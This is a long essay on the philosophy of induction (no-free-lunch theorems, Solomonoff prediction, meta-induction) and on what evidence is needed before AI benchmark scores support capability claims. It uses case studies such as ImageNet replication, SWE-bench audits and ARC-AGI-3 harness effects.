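Probably the most common example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. With F candidates and n training examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln F / (2n)). Suppose a hospital has 10,000 past records and a million candidate rules for predicting which patients will return within a month. The bound is then √(13.8 / 20,000), or about 0.026. If the best rule is wrong for 10% of patients,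 the expected error rate of the chosen rule is at most 12.6%. If the best rule is wrong for 45% of patients, the guarantee still holds but is of little use.

By the same mathematics, an algorithm that picked the rule with the most training mistakes would approach the worst candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the usual algorithm has a justification relative to the model that its opposite lacks. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because once the hospital has fixed its million rules, the algorithm and the rules together make up a data-only method, and in some situations none of those rules works.

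Bayesian updating is also model-dependent, because it needs a prior probability as well as data. For this reason, the philosopher Samir Okasha accepts it even though he rejects general rules of induction. He thinks such a rule would have to tell people what to believe given their data, whereas the result of updating also depends on what they believed before.

This is a mathematical version of the middle view, in which a general procedure takes a local assumption as its input. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see their account as an instance of the local view of induction, though they note that it conflicts with Norton's rejection of every formal scheme. In practice the difference may be small, since the hospital has to show that its list of rules suits the case at hand, much as Norton would require.

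The hospital also has to justify the assumption that its past and future patients are independent draws from the same population. If it changes its admissions policy, the bound no longer applies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that each justification will rest on further assumptions, and that justifying those soon raises the ordinary problem of induction, which lies outside machine learning. They also accept that their distinction fits deep learning less well. Deep learning trains large neural networks, including today's language models, and it is often unclear how to separate the method from the model. A developer may therefore be unable to state the assumption her system relies on.

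### Solomonoff's universal predictor

One universalist response, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is to use a model broad enough to include every pattern a computer could produce. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) say that his theory arguably solves the problem of formalising the best possible inductive inference. They first reduce induction to predicting the next item in a sequence. Questions about tomorrow's weather already have this form, and Rathmanner and Hutter think that classification and other learning problems can be rephrased to fit it.

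The theory combines two old principles. Epicurus advised people to keep every theory that is consistent with what they have observed, and William of Ockham advised them to prefer the simplest. Solomonoff's predictor keeps every computer program that reproduces the data and gives shorter programs more weight. If x is the sequence so far, its weight is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers the programs p that make a chosen computer, the reference machine, produce output beginning with x. Length is in bits, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) / M(x). Suppose a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program both reproduce the data but disagree about what comes next. The shorter one has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much weight.

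If the data come from any process that a computer could simulate, Solomonoff's predictions converge on the true probabilities. The total expected squared error is finite even over an infinite future, and its upper limit grows with the length of the shortest program that describes the process. The no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict this result, because they weight all possible sequences equally. If all infinite sequences of bits are equally likely, the chance of getting one that a program can generate is zero, so this weighting in effect rules out every world in which Solomonoff's method is sure to learn. Solomonoff's assumption that the world is computable is very broad, but it is still an assumption about the world.

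The predictor also depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so switching machines changes program lengths by at most the length of the interpreter. The effect on predictions fades as data accumulate, but it can be very large when there is little data, since even a 100-bit interpreter can change the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Norton's objection to simplicity as a universal guide applies here too, because what counts as simple depends on the programming language, just as it depended on the choice of variables.

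A more practical difficulty is that no computer can calculate M(x). It would have to determine whether each program will ever output x, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no general procedure can do this. A computer can produce better and better approximations, but nobody can tell in general how close they are.

Hilary Putnam had already shown in 1963 that every predictor a computer can run fails on some sequence that a computer can generate. For any such predictor, one can write a program that runs it on the sequence so far, finds which bit it considers more likely to come next, and outputs the other bit. The predictor then favours the wrong bit every time, even though the sequence follows a fixed rule and anyone who has the program can predict it without error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat this diagonal argument as another instance of their weaker no-free-lunch statement.

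Putnam's argument does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor, because no program can run it and so no program can systematically produce the opposite of what it predicts. But every usable approximation is computable, so Putnam's construction defeats it. Rathmanner and Hutter present the ideal predictor as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate, which seems to be the most it can provide.

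### Weighting methods by their past success

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz aims for less than Solomonoff did. He wants a method that is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best method a person has available, even if all the available methods do badly. The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who compared induction to an operation on a gravely ill patient. The doctor doesn't know whether the operation will save the patient, but she is justified in operating because she knows that if anything can save him, the operation will.

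Reichenbach couldn't show that induction has this property, because a clairvoyant might predict events that follow no pattern an inductive method would find. Schurz therefore applies induction to prediction methods instead of events, and calls this meta-induction. If a clairvoyant predicted well, the meta-inductivist would notice her record and start to follow her predictions.

Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, describes a game in which several methods predict each new event and receive a score between 0 and 1. Always copying the current leader is risky, because an unlucky or hostile sequence of events can make each leader fail as soon as the meta-inductivist copies it. She therefore predicts a weighted average. With m methods, the weight of a method after n rounds is proportional to

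exp(η × its total score so far), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)).

Suppose there are two methods and 99 rounds have passed, so η is about 0.24. If their total scores are 80 and 60, the better method gets about 99% of the weight. If the scores are 80 and 75, it gets about 76%.

For suitable scoring rules, Schurz draws on earlier theorems in machine learning to show that the average score of the best method can exceed the meta-inductivist's by at most

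1.77 × √(ln m / n).

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 1.77 × √(2.303 / 1,000), or about 0.085. If the best method has averaged 0.80, she has averaged at least 0.715. After 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to about 0.027. The bound requires no assumption about the events, which may be random, chaotic or chosen by an opponent who wants her to fail.

Sterkenburg shows in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that, under a logarithmic scoring rule, a Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities for all the methods is a meta-inductivist. Under this rule, the bound is (ln m) / n, or about 0.002 for 10 methods and 1,000 rounds.

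Putnam's argument doesn't refute this result. It shows that for any computable predictor, and for the meta-inductivist too, there is a sequence that some other method predicts perfectly. But as Schurz pointed out in *Meta-Induction* (2020), she would soon imitate that method if she had access to it, and he thinks a method she can't access is irrelevant to what she should believe. The guarantee also holds when new methods keep joining the pool, as long as the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially.

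Wolpert has suggested that meta-induction implicitly favours worlds in which induction works. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that it isn't tied to any prior distribution. Schurz has the stronger argument, because the bound guaranteeing that meta-induction does almost as well as the best method in its pool holds for each sequence of events separately. If the world is chosen uniformly at random, meta-induction does no better on average than any other method, but the bound still holds.

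### Does the guarantee extend to ordinary induction?

Schurz also hopes to justify ordinary induction. He adds the premise that inductive methods have so far predicted better than non-inductive ones. Since meta-induction favours whichever methods have predicted best, he concludes that people are justified in continuing to favour inductive methods. He doesn't think this argument is circular, because the case for meta-induction is purely mathematical.

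Sterkenburg accepts much of this but thinks it needs a stronger premise. Suppose science has 30% of the weight and seventy rivals have 1% each. Science is by far the most successful single method, but together the rivals could pull the weighted average towards the opposite prediction. Following science is justified only if its record is so much better than its rivals' that it has nearly all the weight. Even then, Sterkenburg argues, the justification holds only "for now", because a rival might do better in future and meta-induction would then favour it. He also points out that the guarantee is only as good as the methods someone chose to compare.

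Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, replies that new evidence can overturn any scientific theory, so a justification that depends on present evidence is no worse than what science normally offers. He takes more seriously the worry that meta-induction recommends a prediction only for the next event. He responds by extending the prediction game to distant events and to past events, such as ice ages, that nobody used in designing the methods. If the successful methods keep giving probabilities that depend on how often events happened and not on their order, he argues, people may generalise beyond the next event. He concedes that laws meant to hold for all eternity need support from further principles.

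Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, rejects even the conclusion that science is justified for now. Sterkenburg's version of the argument assumes that if a method gives nearly the same prediction as a justified method, using it is justified too. Henderson's counterexample is a coin toss that happens to agree with a careful scientific forecast, which doesn't justify tossing coins. Agreement transfers justification only when there is a suitable reason for the agreement. Meta-induction succeeds by exploiting the successes of methods such as science, but science succeeds because of how the world is structured, not because it resembles meta-induction.

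Schurz holds that, since people have to act on some probabilities, it is rational to adopt the ones meta-induction recommends. This principle might help to answer Henderson's objection, but it seems to justify relying on the weighted average and not on the inductive methods that contribute to it, so the objection stands. The objection matters less to a working forecaster, who can use the weighted average directly.

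Schurz and Paul Thorn argue in *The material theory of object-induction and the universal optimality of meta-induction* that Norton's theory and Schurz's are complementary. Norton denies that any rule for inferring events from events is reliable everywhere. Schurz's theorem is about combining methods and guarantees only that the combination will do nearly as well as the best of them, so both claims can be true. In a new domain, local facts determine which methods work, and the meta-inductivist can find out which ones do by tracking their success, even without knowing those facts. But she can't create a good method, and averaging the methods in her pool won't help if they are all useless.

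### One number for intelligence

Solomonoff's weighting also led to a proposal for measuring all capabilities on one scale. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent, meaning any system that acts and receives rewards, as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that the maximum is 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a reference machine. The sum covers all computable environments with bounded total reward and gives simpler ones more weight. An agent scores well if it does well across many environments, regardless of what it is made of or how it works.

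Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because K is incomputable. Even an exact score wouldn't settle which of two agents is more capable, because their ranking can depend on the machine used to describe the environments. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two environments, a maze and a market. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the market, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. If the maze takes 2 bits to describe and the market 5, A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.23 and B scores 0.10. On a machine that describes the market in 2 bits and the maze in 5, the ranking reverses even though both agents behave as before, with A scoring about 0.08 and B about 0.21.

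Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. For example, a machine can have a very short program for an environment that gives full reward as long as the agent stays idle and nothing once it acts. Because environments with shorter programs get more weight, this one dominates the score. Conversely, AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed to maximise expected reward across all computable environments, scores close to the minimum on some machines. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

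The choice of reference machine distorts the intelligence score more than it distorts prediction. Data gradually correct a predictor's strange starting weights, but the intelligence score is a single sum with fixed weights. One could require a "natural" reference machine, but no definition of "natural" is generally accepted. People who build empirical scales of capability face a milder version of this problem when they choose which tasks to include.

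### From learning algorithms to evaluators

These theorems all concern programs that predict or learn. Showing that they also apply to evaluators of AI systems requires a further argument.

The rule "any model that scores above 90% on the test for its field has the capability" resembles a data-only method, because it turns a score into a verdict without using information about the field. By analogy with the weaker no-free-lunch statement, one would expect the rule to fail somewhere. It fails when the test answers have leaked, but an evaluator can see this without a theorem. The theorems don't show how often such failures occur in practice. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress, the theorems also cover only formal rules that fully determine a conclusion from the data. An evaluator who reads the answers, asks where the training data came from and consults a doctor about the medical questions may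 not be following such a rule.

Meta-induction comes closer to something evaluators could use. They could treat benchmark scores, expert judgement and small trials as competing methods for forecasting how well AI systems will do in actual use, and weight each by its track record. This would be a universal procedure in Schurz's sense. However, it requires forecasts, a way of scoring them and a steady supply of outcomes. Sterkenburg notes that the right scoring rule may depend heavily on context, and quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's warning that data often arrive all at once rather than in sequence. Benchmark results also usually arrive all at once.

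The bound also shows how much feedback the guarantee needs. With four forecasting methods and 50 observed deployments, the bound is 1.77 × √(1.386 / 50), or about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too loose to help much. Evaluators would need about 5,000 deployments to bring it down to 0.03. The bound covers the worst case, and the weighted average may do much better when events aren't adversarial. But to count on that in a particular field, evaluators would need evidence about that field.

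## From a benchmark score to a capability claim, step by step

Evaluators rarely have the thousands of scored deployments that meta-induction would need. Usually they have one benchmark score and some knowledge of how the test came about. Freiesleben and Zezulka, whose paper the journal *Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2026, set out what else evaluators need before a score supports a conclusion. In symbols,

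M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion. Without A, the score shows only that these models got these results on these items.

The scheme comes from educational testing, where Michael Kane developed an argument-based account of validity. He holds that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test. An algebra exam may be good evidence that a pupil has learned this year's algebra and poor evidence that she would make a good engineer, so whether the exam is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Denny Borsboom and colleagues hold a rival view, that validity depends on a causal link between the property of interest and the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two views are compatible, because Borsboom's is about what validity is and Kane's is about how to establish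 it.

Their procedure, which is standard in educational and psychological testing, has four steps:

1. State the intended conclusion, including its scope and the smaller inferences that lead to it.
2. State conditions under which each of those inferences would be sound.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again.

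Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge. One failed span can make the bridge useless even if the others are sound, so evaluators should spend most of their effort on the weakest inference.

### The five inferences

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five inferences that people draw from benchmark scores, each with its own conditions.

| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
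| Generalization | The model would do about as well on new items from the same source | The model is independent of the test items; the items are independent draws from one population; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
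| Conceptualization | It would do about as well on the task that the benchmark stands for | The test problem captures the essentials of the task; the data represent its range of cases; the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | No method could do much better | The models are diverse and had enough data; the data include the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on the score by a particular rule | The rule reflects costs and benefits; it is fair across groups; it has no harmful effects on the wider system |

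Few claims need all five steps. A claim about a broad task needs generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization, which together have eight conditions. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If they aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. Freiesleben and Zezulka offer these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so the conclusion might still be true when one fails, but the evaluator would then need some other reason to believe it.

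Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim instead of the score. They ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook, or about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, which can't. They also ask whether the claim is about the measured property or a different one, and whether the argument relies on a construct as an intermediate step.

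In the olympiad example from Salaudeen and colleagues, an evaluator could argue directly from the olympiad score to success on textbook problems. Or she could argue that the score shows mathematical reasoning, and that anything with mathematical reasoning can solve textbook problems. The indirect argument requires evidence for both steps, so it makes her task harder if she only wants to know about textbook problems. The researchers also warn against discarding a benchmark because it can't support the most ambitious claim made from it, since it may support a more modest one.

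### What a margin of error covers

Generalization is the easiest of the five to quantify. A score of 80% on 500 independent items has a 95% interval of about 3.5 percentage points either way, calculated as for the 400 randomly drawn questions. Halving the interval would take four times as many items.

Comparing two models often requires fewer items if both answer the same ones. If one model scores 80% and another 83% on separate sets of 500, the margin on the difference is about 4.8 points, so the lead could easily be luck. If both answer the same 500 items, only the items that one solves and the other fails affect the difference. Suppose the higher-scoring model solves 25 items that the other fails, and fails 10 that the other solves. Then the margin is about 2.3 points, and the three-point lead is probably real.

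These calculations assume that the items are independent. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka, 2025) gives the example of a test with 100 nearly identical crystals. By its formula, a correlation of 0.99 between the samples leaves only about 14 independent test points. The usual formula for the average of n equally correlated results, n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.99), leaves about one.

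Even a small correlation between results can widen the margin of error. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, has 500 items from 12 open-source projects. Suppose each project supplies about 42 items and the correlation between results within a project is 0.05. For a claim about how the model would do on other projects, the 500 items then provide about as much information as 164 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3.5 points to about 6.

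The interval reflects only the chance involved in sampling the items. It doesn't account for possible errors in the answer key, the model having seen the answers during training, or users asking different kinds of questions. Adding items doesn't help with any of these. With 50,000 items, the margin would fall to about a third of a point, but leaked answers could still inflate the score by ten points.

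### ImageNet: reliable rankings, unreliable levels

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in its best-known benchmark, models sort images into 1,000 categories. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals on this benchmark by about 11 percentage points, which helped start the current era of deep learning. The lowest reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Many researchers took this as progress on image classification in general.

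Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked the generalization step in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set the same way as the original. They took images from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and selected 10,000 images. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. The model that did best on the old images fell from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44%. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is at most about one point either way, so chance can't explain the drop.

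The obvious suspect was overfitting, since researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for years. But then later models, which came out of more of this tuning, should have lost more than earlier ones, and they generally lost slightly less. On average,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 70% on the old images would get about 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would get about 68.6%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose only the easiest candidate images, the models' scores almost exactly matched their original ones.

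*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) gives a reason why the new images may have been harder than intended. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets using the share of workers who agreed that an image showed a given object. With ten workers per image, this share is noisy, and selecting images by a noisy measure biases the result. In the reply, repeating the matching with only five workers per image increased the drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points. Some of the apparent failure to generalize therefore came from the replication itself. Still, a careful team trying to copy a test could not reproduce its difficulty, which is a reason for caution about any exact accuracy figure.

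The order of the models hardly changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka report similar findings for extrapolation. In one study, 16 models trained on ImageNet kept nearly the same ranking on other image tasks. In another, six learning methods that had improved ImageNet scores brought similar gains when used to train models on a different dataset. In several of these studies, though, absolute scores fell sharply on new data. Small corruptions of an image can also cause large drops.

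The conceptualization step also has weaknesses, since about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label but the benchmark accepts only one. To compensate, the challenge gives credit if the right label is among a model's five guesses. A model can therefore get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer even if its other four guesses are tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. When experts supplied several labels for each image, the gaps between models shrank, so small differences in rank may mean little.

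Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore narrow the claim from levels of performance to rankings of models. A model that does better on ImageNet will usually do better on other image tasks, and this is enough to show that the field is making progress. But someone who wants to use a model to sort medical scans needs to know how often it will be wrong, and she can't learn that from the ranking.

### Fragile Families: reliable levels, unreliable rankings

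In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, the same four steps lead to almost the opposite result. Sociologists had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years. They asked research teams to predict outcomes for the children and their households at age 15, and the teams submitted 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for household material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a parent being laid off.

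The low level of these scores is well supported, because the organisers tested the models on survey answers that were not yet public. The rankings are not well supported, because the winning model for predicting grades changed more than half the time when researchers repeatedly redrew the test set from the same data. The general finding that a benchmark supports rankings better than levels therefore holds for image classification but not here, so researchers need to check in each field which kind of claim a benchmark supports.

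Some social scientists wanted to draw the stronger conclusion that life outcomes are inherently hard to predict, which requires the predictability inference. The variety of the 160 models makes it less likely that everyone overlooked a better method. But the data contained 12,942 features for only 4,242 families, so a useful pattern may have been too hard to find.

The survey may also have missed things that matter. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, focusing on children whose grades the models had got wrong. One child had done better than predicted thanks to a strong network of people outside the immediate family, which the survey hadn't asked about. The survey could not have captured other causes, such as events after the last interview. Adolescents may be unusually hard to predict, too. A study of people in their forties reached 0.53 for hourly wages on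 the same scale.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that, with the data usually available, predictions of individual life outcomes are very likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people. Even this doesn't determine what a government should do. Officials who wrongly believe that outcomes are unpredictable may give up on useful programmes, while those who wrongly believe that they are predictable may send help to the wrong families. Choosing between these risks is part of the decision inference, which needs value judgements as well as scores.

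The predictability conditions also apply to claims that AI systems can't do something. Low scores from every model on the market show that a task is beyond current AI only if the evaluators tried suitable tools and settings and the test was fair. In 2026, several benchmarks failed to meet one of these requirements.

### Broken items and leaked answers

Each SWE-bench Verified item is a real software fault. The model receives a description of the fault and the code as it was before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies hidden tests. The highest score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark.

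OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Most often, the tests required a detail that the description left out. In one case they required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair with another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three faults that the original programmer had fixed together, but the description mentioned only one of them.

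That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%. OpenAI chose these problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the other 362.

Models had nevertheless solved some problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31. On one, its written reasoning contained details from the release notes of a later version of the software, including the option that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem given only its identification number.

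Bad tests lower the score, while seeing the problems in training raises it. OpenAI found that this exposure helps most on problems with incomplete descriptions. Because the two effects work in opposite directions, nobody can say whether 80.9% is too high or too low as an estimate of how often the best model would repair an unfamiliar fault under fair tests. The sampling margin of about 3.4 points doesn't account for either effect.

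OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by humans identified 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, and engineers reviewing the tasks separately identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

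These figures imply that the best model passed many broken tasks. Its 80.3% rate is about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. A pass on a broken task is not good evidence that a model can repair software, because the tests may accept an incomplete repair, or the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or memorized the answer.

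Mathematics has clearer answers than software, but its benchmarks also need checking. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A new version released a month later corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondary source, reports that all scores rose and rankings stayed broadly the same.

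If that is right, rankings on FrontierMath, like those on ImageNet, were more robust than score levels. Keeping the problems private reduces the risk of leaks, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Evidence that OpenAI's models are independent of the test must therefore cover how the company handled that access, which isn't an issue for other developers. Models submit a short program that returns an answer, so a correct submission shows that the model found the answer but not that it could prove it.

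### One model, two scores

The same model can get two very different scores on a test even when the items are sound and none have leaked. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what happens, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model from September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%.

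The difference comes from the harness, meaning the software, tools and prompts around a model during a test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
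|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves from the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

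OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its customers get. It has an obvious interest in the higher score, but the argument is good if the claim is about what customers can do with the product. ARC Prize now reports both results, but keeps the Standard harness because it tests every developer's model in the same way. The Standard harness is more useful for a claim about which model is better under equal conditions.

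Freiesleben and Zezulka's f stands for the thing under test. For an image classifier, f is the program, but for Astra it is the model together with its harness, so the two scores belong to two different systems. Harding and Sharadin credit a model with a capability if it succeeds reliably under some conditions. By that standard, the higher score is good evidence that Astra can solve games of this kind, and Sol's low score in the Standard harness was never good evidence that Sol couldn't.

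Journalists mixed the two conditions almost immediately. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so its lead was still large, but about 55 points rather than 92.

The human baseline is also easy to misread. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games. The two are compatible because the score also depends on how few actions a player takes. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a perfect score is limited evidence of what a system can do outside them.

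### What carries over from one field to another

These cases need different evidence to answer much the same questions. To find out whether models were independent of the test items, computer vision researchers built a second test set, sociologists held back unpublished survey answers, and OpenAI questioned models about old software repairs. None of these methods would work everywhere. Sociologists can't produce a second set of 15-year family histories in a few months, and ImageNet's creators can't hold back photographs that are already famous.

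Materials science has the same problems, in forms that only a specialist would notice. Many models predict a material's band gap, which determines how well it conducts electricity. The large datasets contain computed values, and the standard calculation underestimates the gap. As Alampara and colleagues point out, a model can therefore predict the computed values very accurately and be consistently wrong about real materials. No statistic from the test would reveal this, but a materials scientist knows it from comparing computed band gaps with measured ones.

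She also has to decide which materials count as the same. Two crystals with the same chemical composition but different atomic positions may be duplicates if the model predicts a property that depends only on composition, but not if it predicts other properties. Test items must be independent in either case, but nobody can check that they are without knowing which property the model predicts.

Rankings also need evidence specific to each benchmark. Alampara and colleagues found that the order of language models on ChemBench, a benchmark of chemistry questions, changes with the scoring rule and the weight given to each topic. It would therefore be wrong to assume from ImageNet that rankings on ChemBench are reliable.

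All this supports the middle view, and Norton would probably agree that the premises need local support. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme, the score and the assumptions together are supposed to imply the conclusion. Nearly all the inductive risk therefore lies in the evidence for the assumptions, and that evidence consists largely of facts about photographs, families or crystals. Only a list of questions to ask carries over between fields, but it is useful because people in one field can learn from mistakes in another. A chemist, for example, might check for leaked answers after reading about SWE-bench.

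### Is the framework too flexible?

One could object that a framework this flexible settles nothing. Any score can be connected to any conclusion by assuming "if a model gets this score, the conclusion is true", so the formula M(F) ∧ A → I excludes no claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka also let the evaluator decide which other benchmarks are relevant and how much evidence is enough, so two evaluators could follow all four steps and still disagree. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that no single checklist can resolve every question of validity, and note that psychologists are still improving intelligence tests after more than a century.

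The objection is right about the formula but underestimates the conditions. An evaluator who relies on the trivial assumption has to support it at the third step, and she will usually have no evidence for it. The conditions in the table are more specific, and they have ruled out claims that people wanted to make, including the claim that the Fragile Families results show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after finding that many of the tests didn't measure success properly.

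A more serious weakness is that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so when one fails, a defender of the claim can say that a weaker condition would have been enough. Sometimes this is legitimate. Years of tuning against the ImageNet test set violated the independence condition, but researchers showed with new data that the rankings held anyway, and proved that some reuse of test data does limited harm. However, the four steps don't prevent a defender from making the same argument without data or proof.

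Alampara and colleagues describe teams that try a model on several datasets and then write as if the one with the best result had been their target all along. Evaluators can't so easily change the conditions after the test if they have said in advance which claim they are testing, which harness they will use, and what share of faulty items would make them abandon the claim.

She still has to decide what that share should be. Freiesleben and Zezulka say the standard of evidence should depend on the consequences of interpreting and using the score. A team choosing between two coding assistants might tolerate a benchmark with 16% faulty items if both assistants face the same faults, but a company deciding whether to let one of them repair hospital software without human review should not.

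## Whether a test measures the capability it is named after

A benchmark may have sound items, no leaked answers and a suitable harness and still have a misleading name. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its creators had in mind, such as reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish five inferences, of which conceptualization depends most directly on construct validity.

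GSM8K is a widely used set of school word problems. Its creators offered it as a probe of informal reasoning, but solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating it as a test of "logical reasoning".

### How often the creators of benchmarks check

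Bean and colleagues studied how common such problems are. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

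| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Items taken only from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 46.6% |
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 84.0% |

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Together, the first two rows imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks have a definition that researchers widely accept (0.782 × 0.522). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query.

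These shares describe what the papers report, so a benchmark could still be valid even if its paper never discusses validity. The coding also took judgement, and when pairs of reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out tests that AI companies release without peer review. Even so, the missing definitions matter, because if a paper introduces a reasoning test without defining reasoning, nobody can check whether the test measures it.

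### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what such a check involves. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the network account in 1955. On their view, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe, and a test is valid if its scores relate to other scores as this "nomological network" predicts. Anyone building a reasoning benchmark would therefore have to state what reasoning should and shouldn't correlate with, and then collect scores on those things too.

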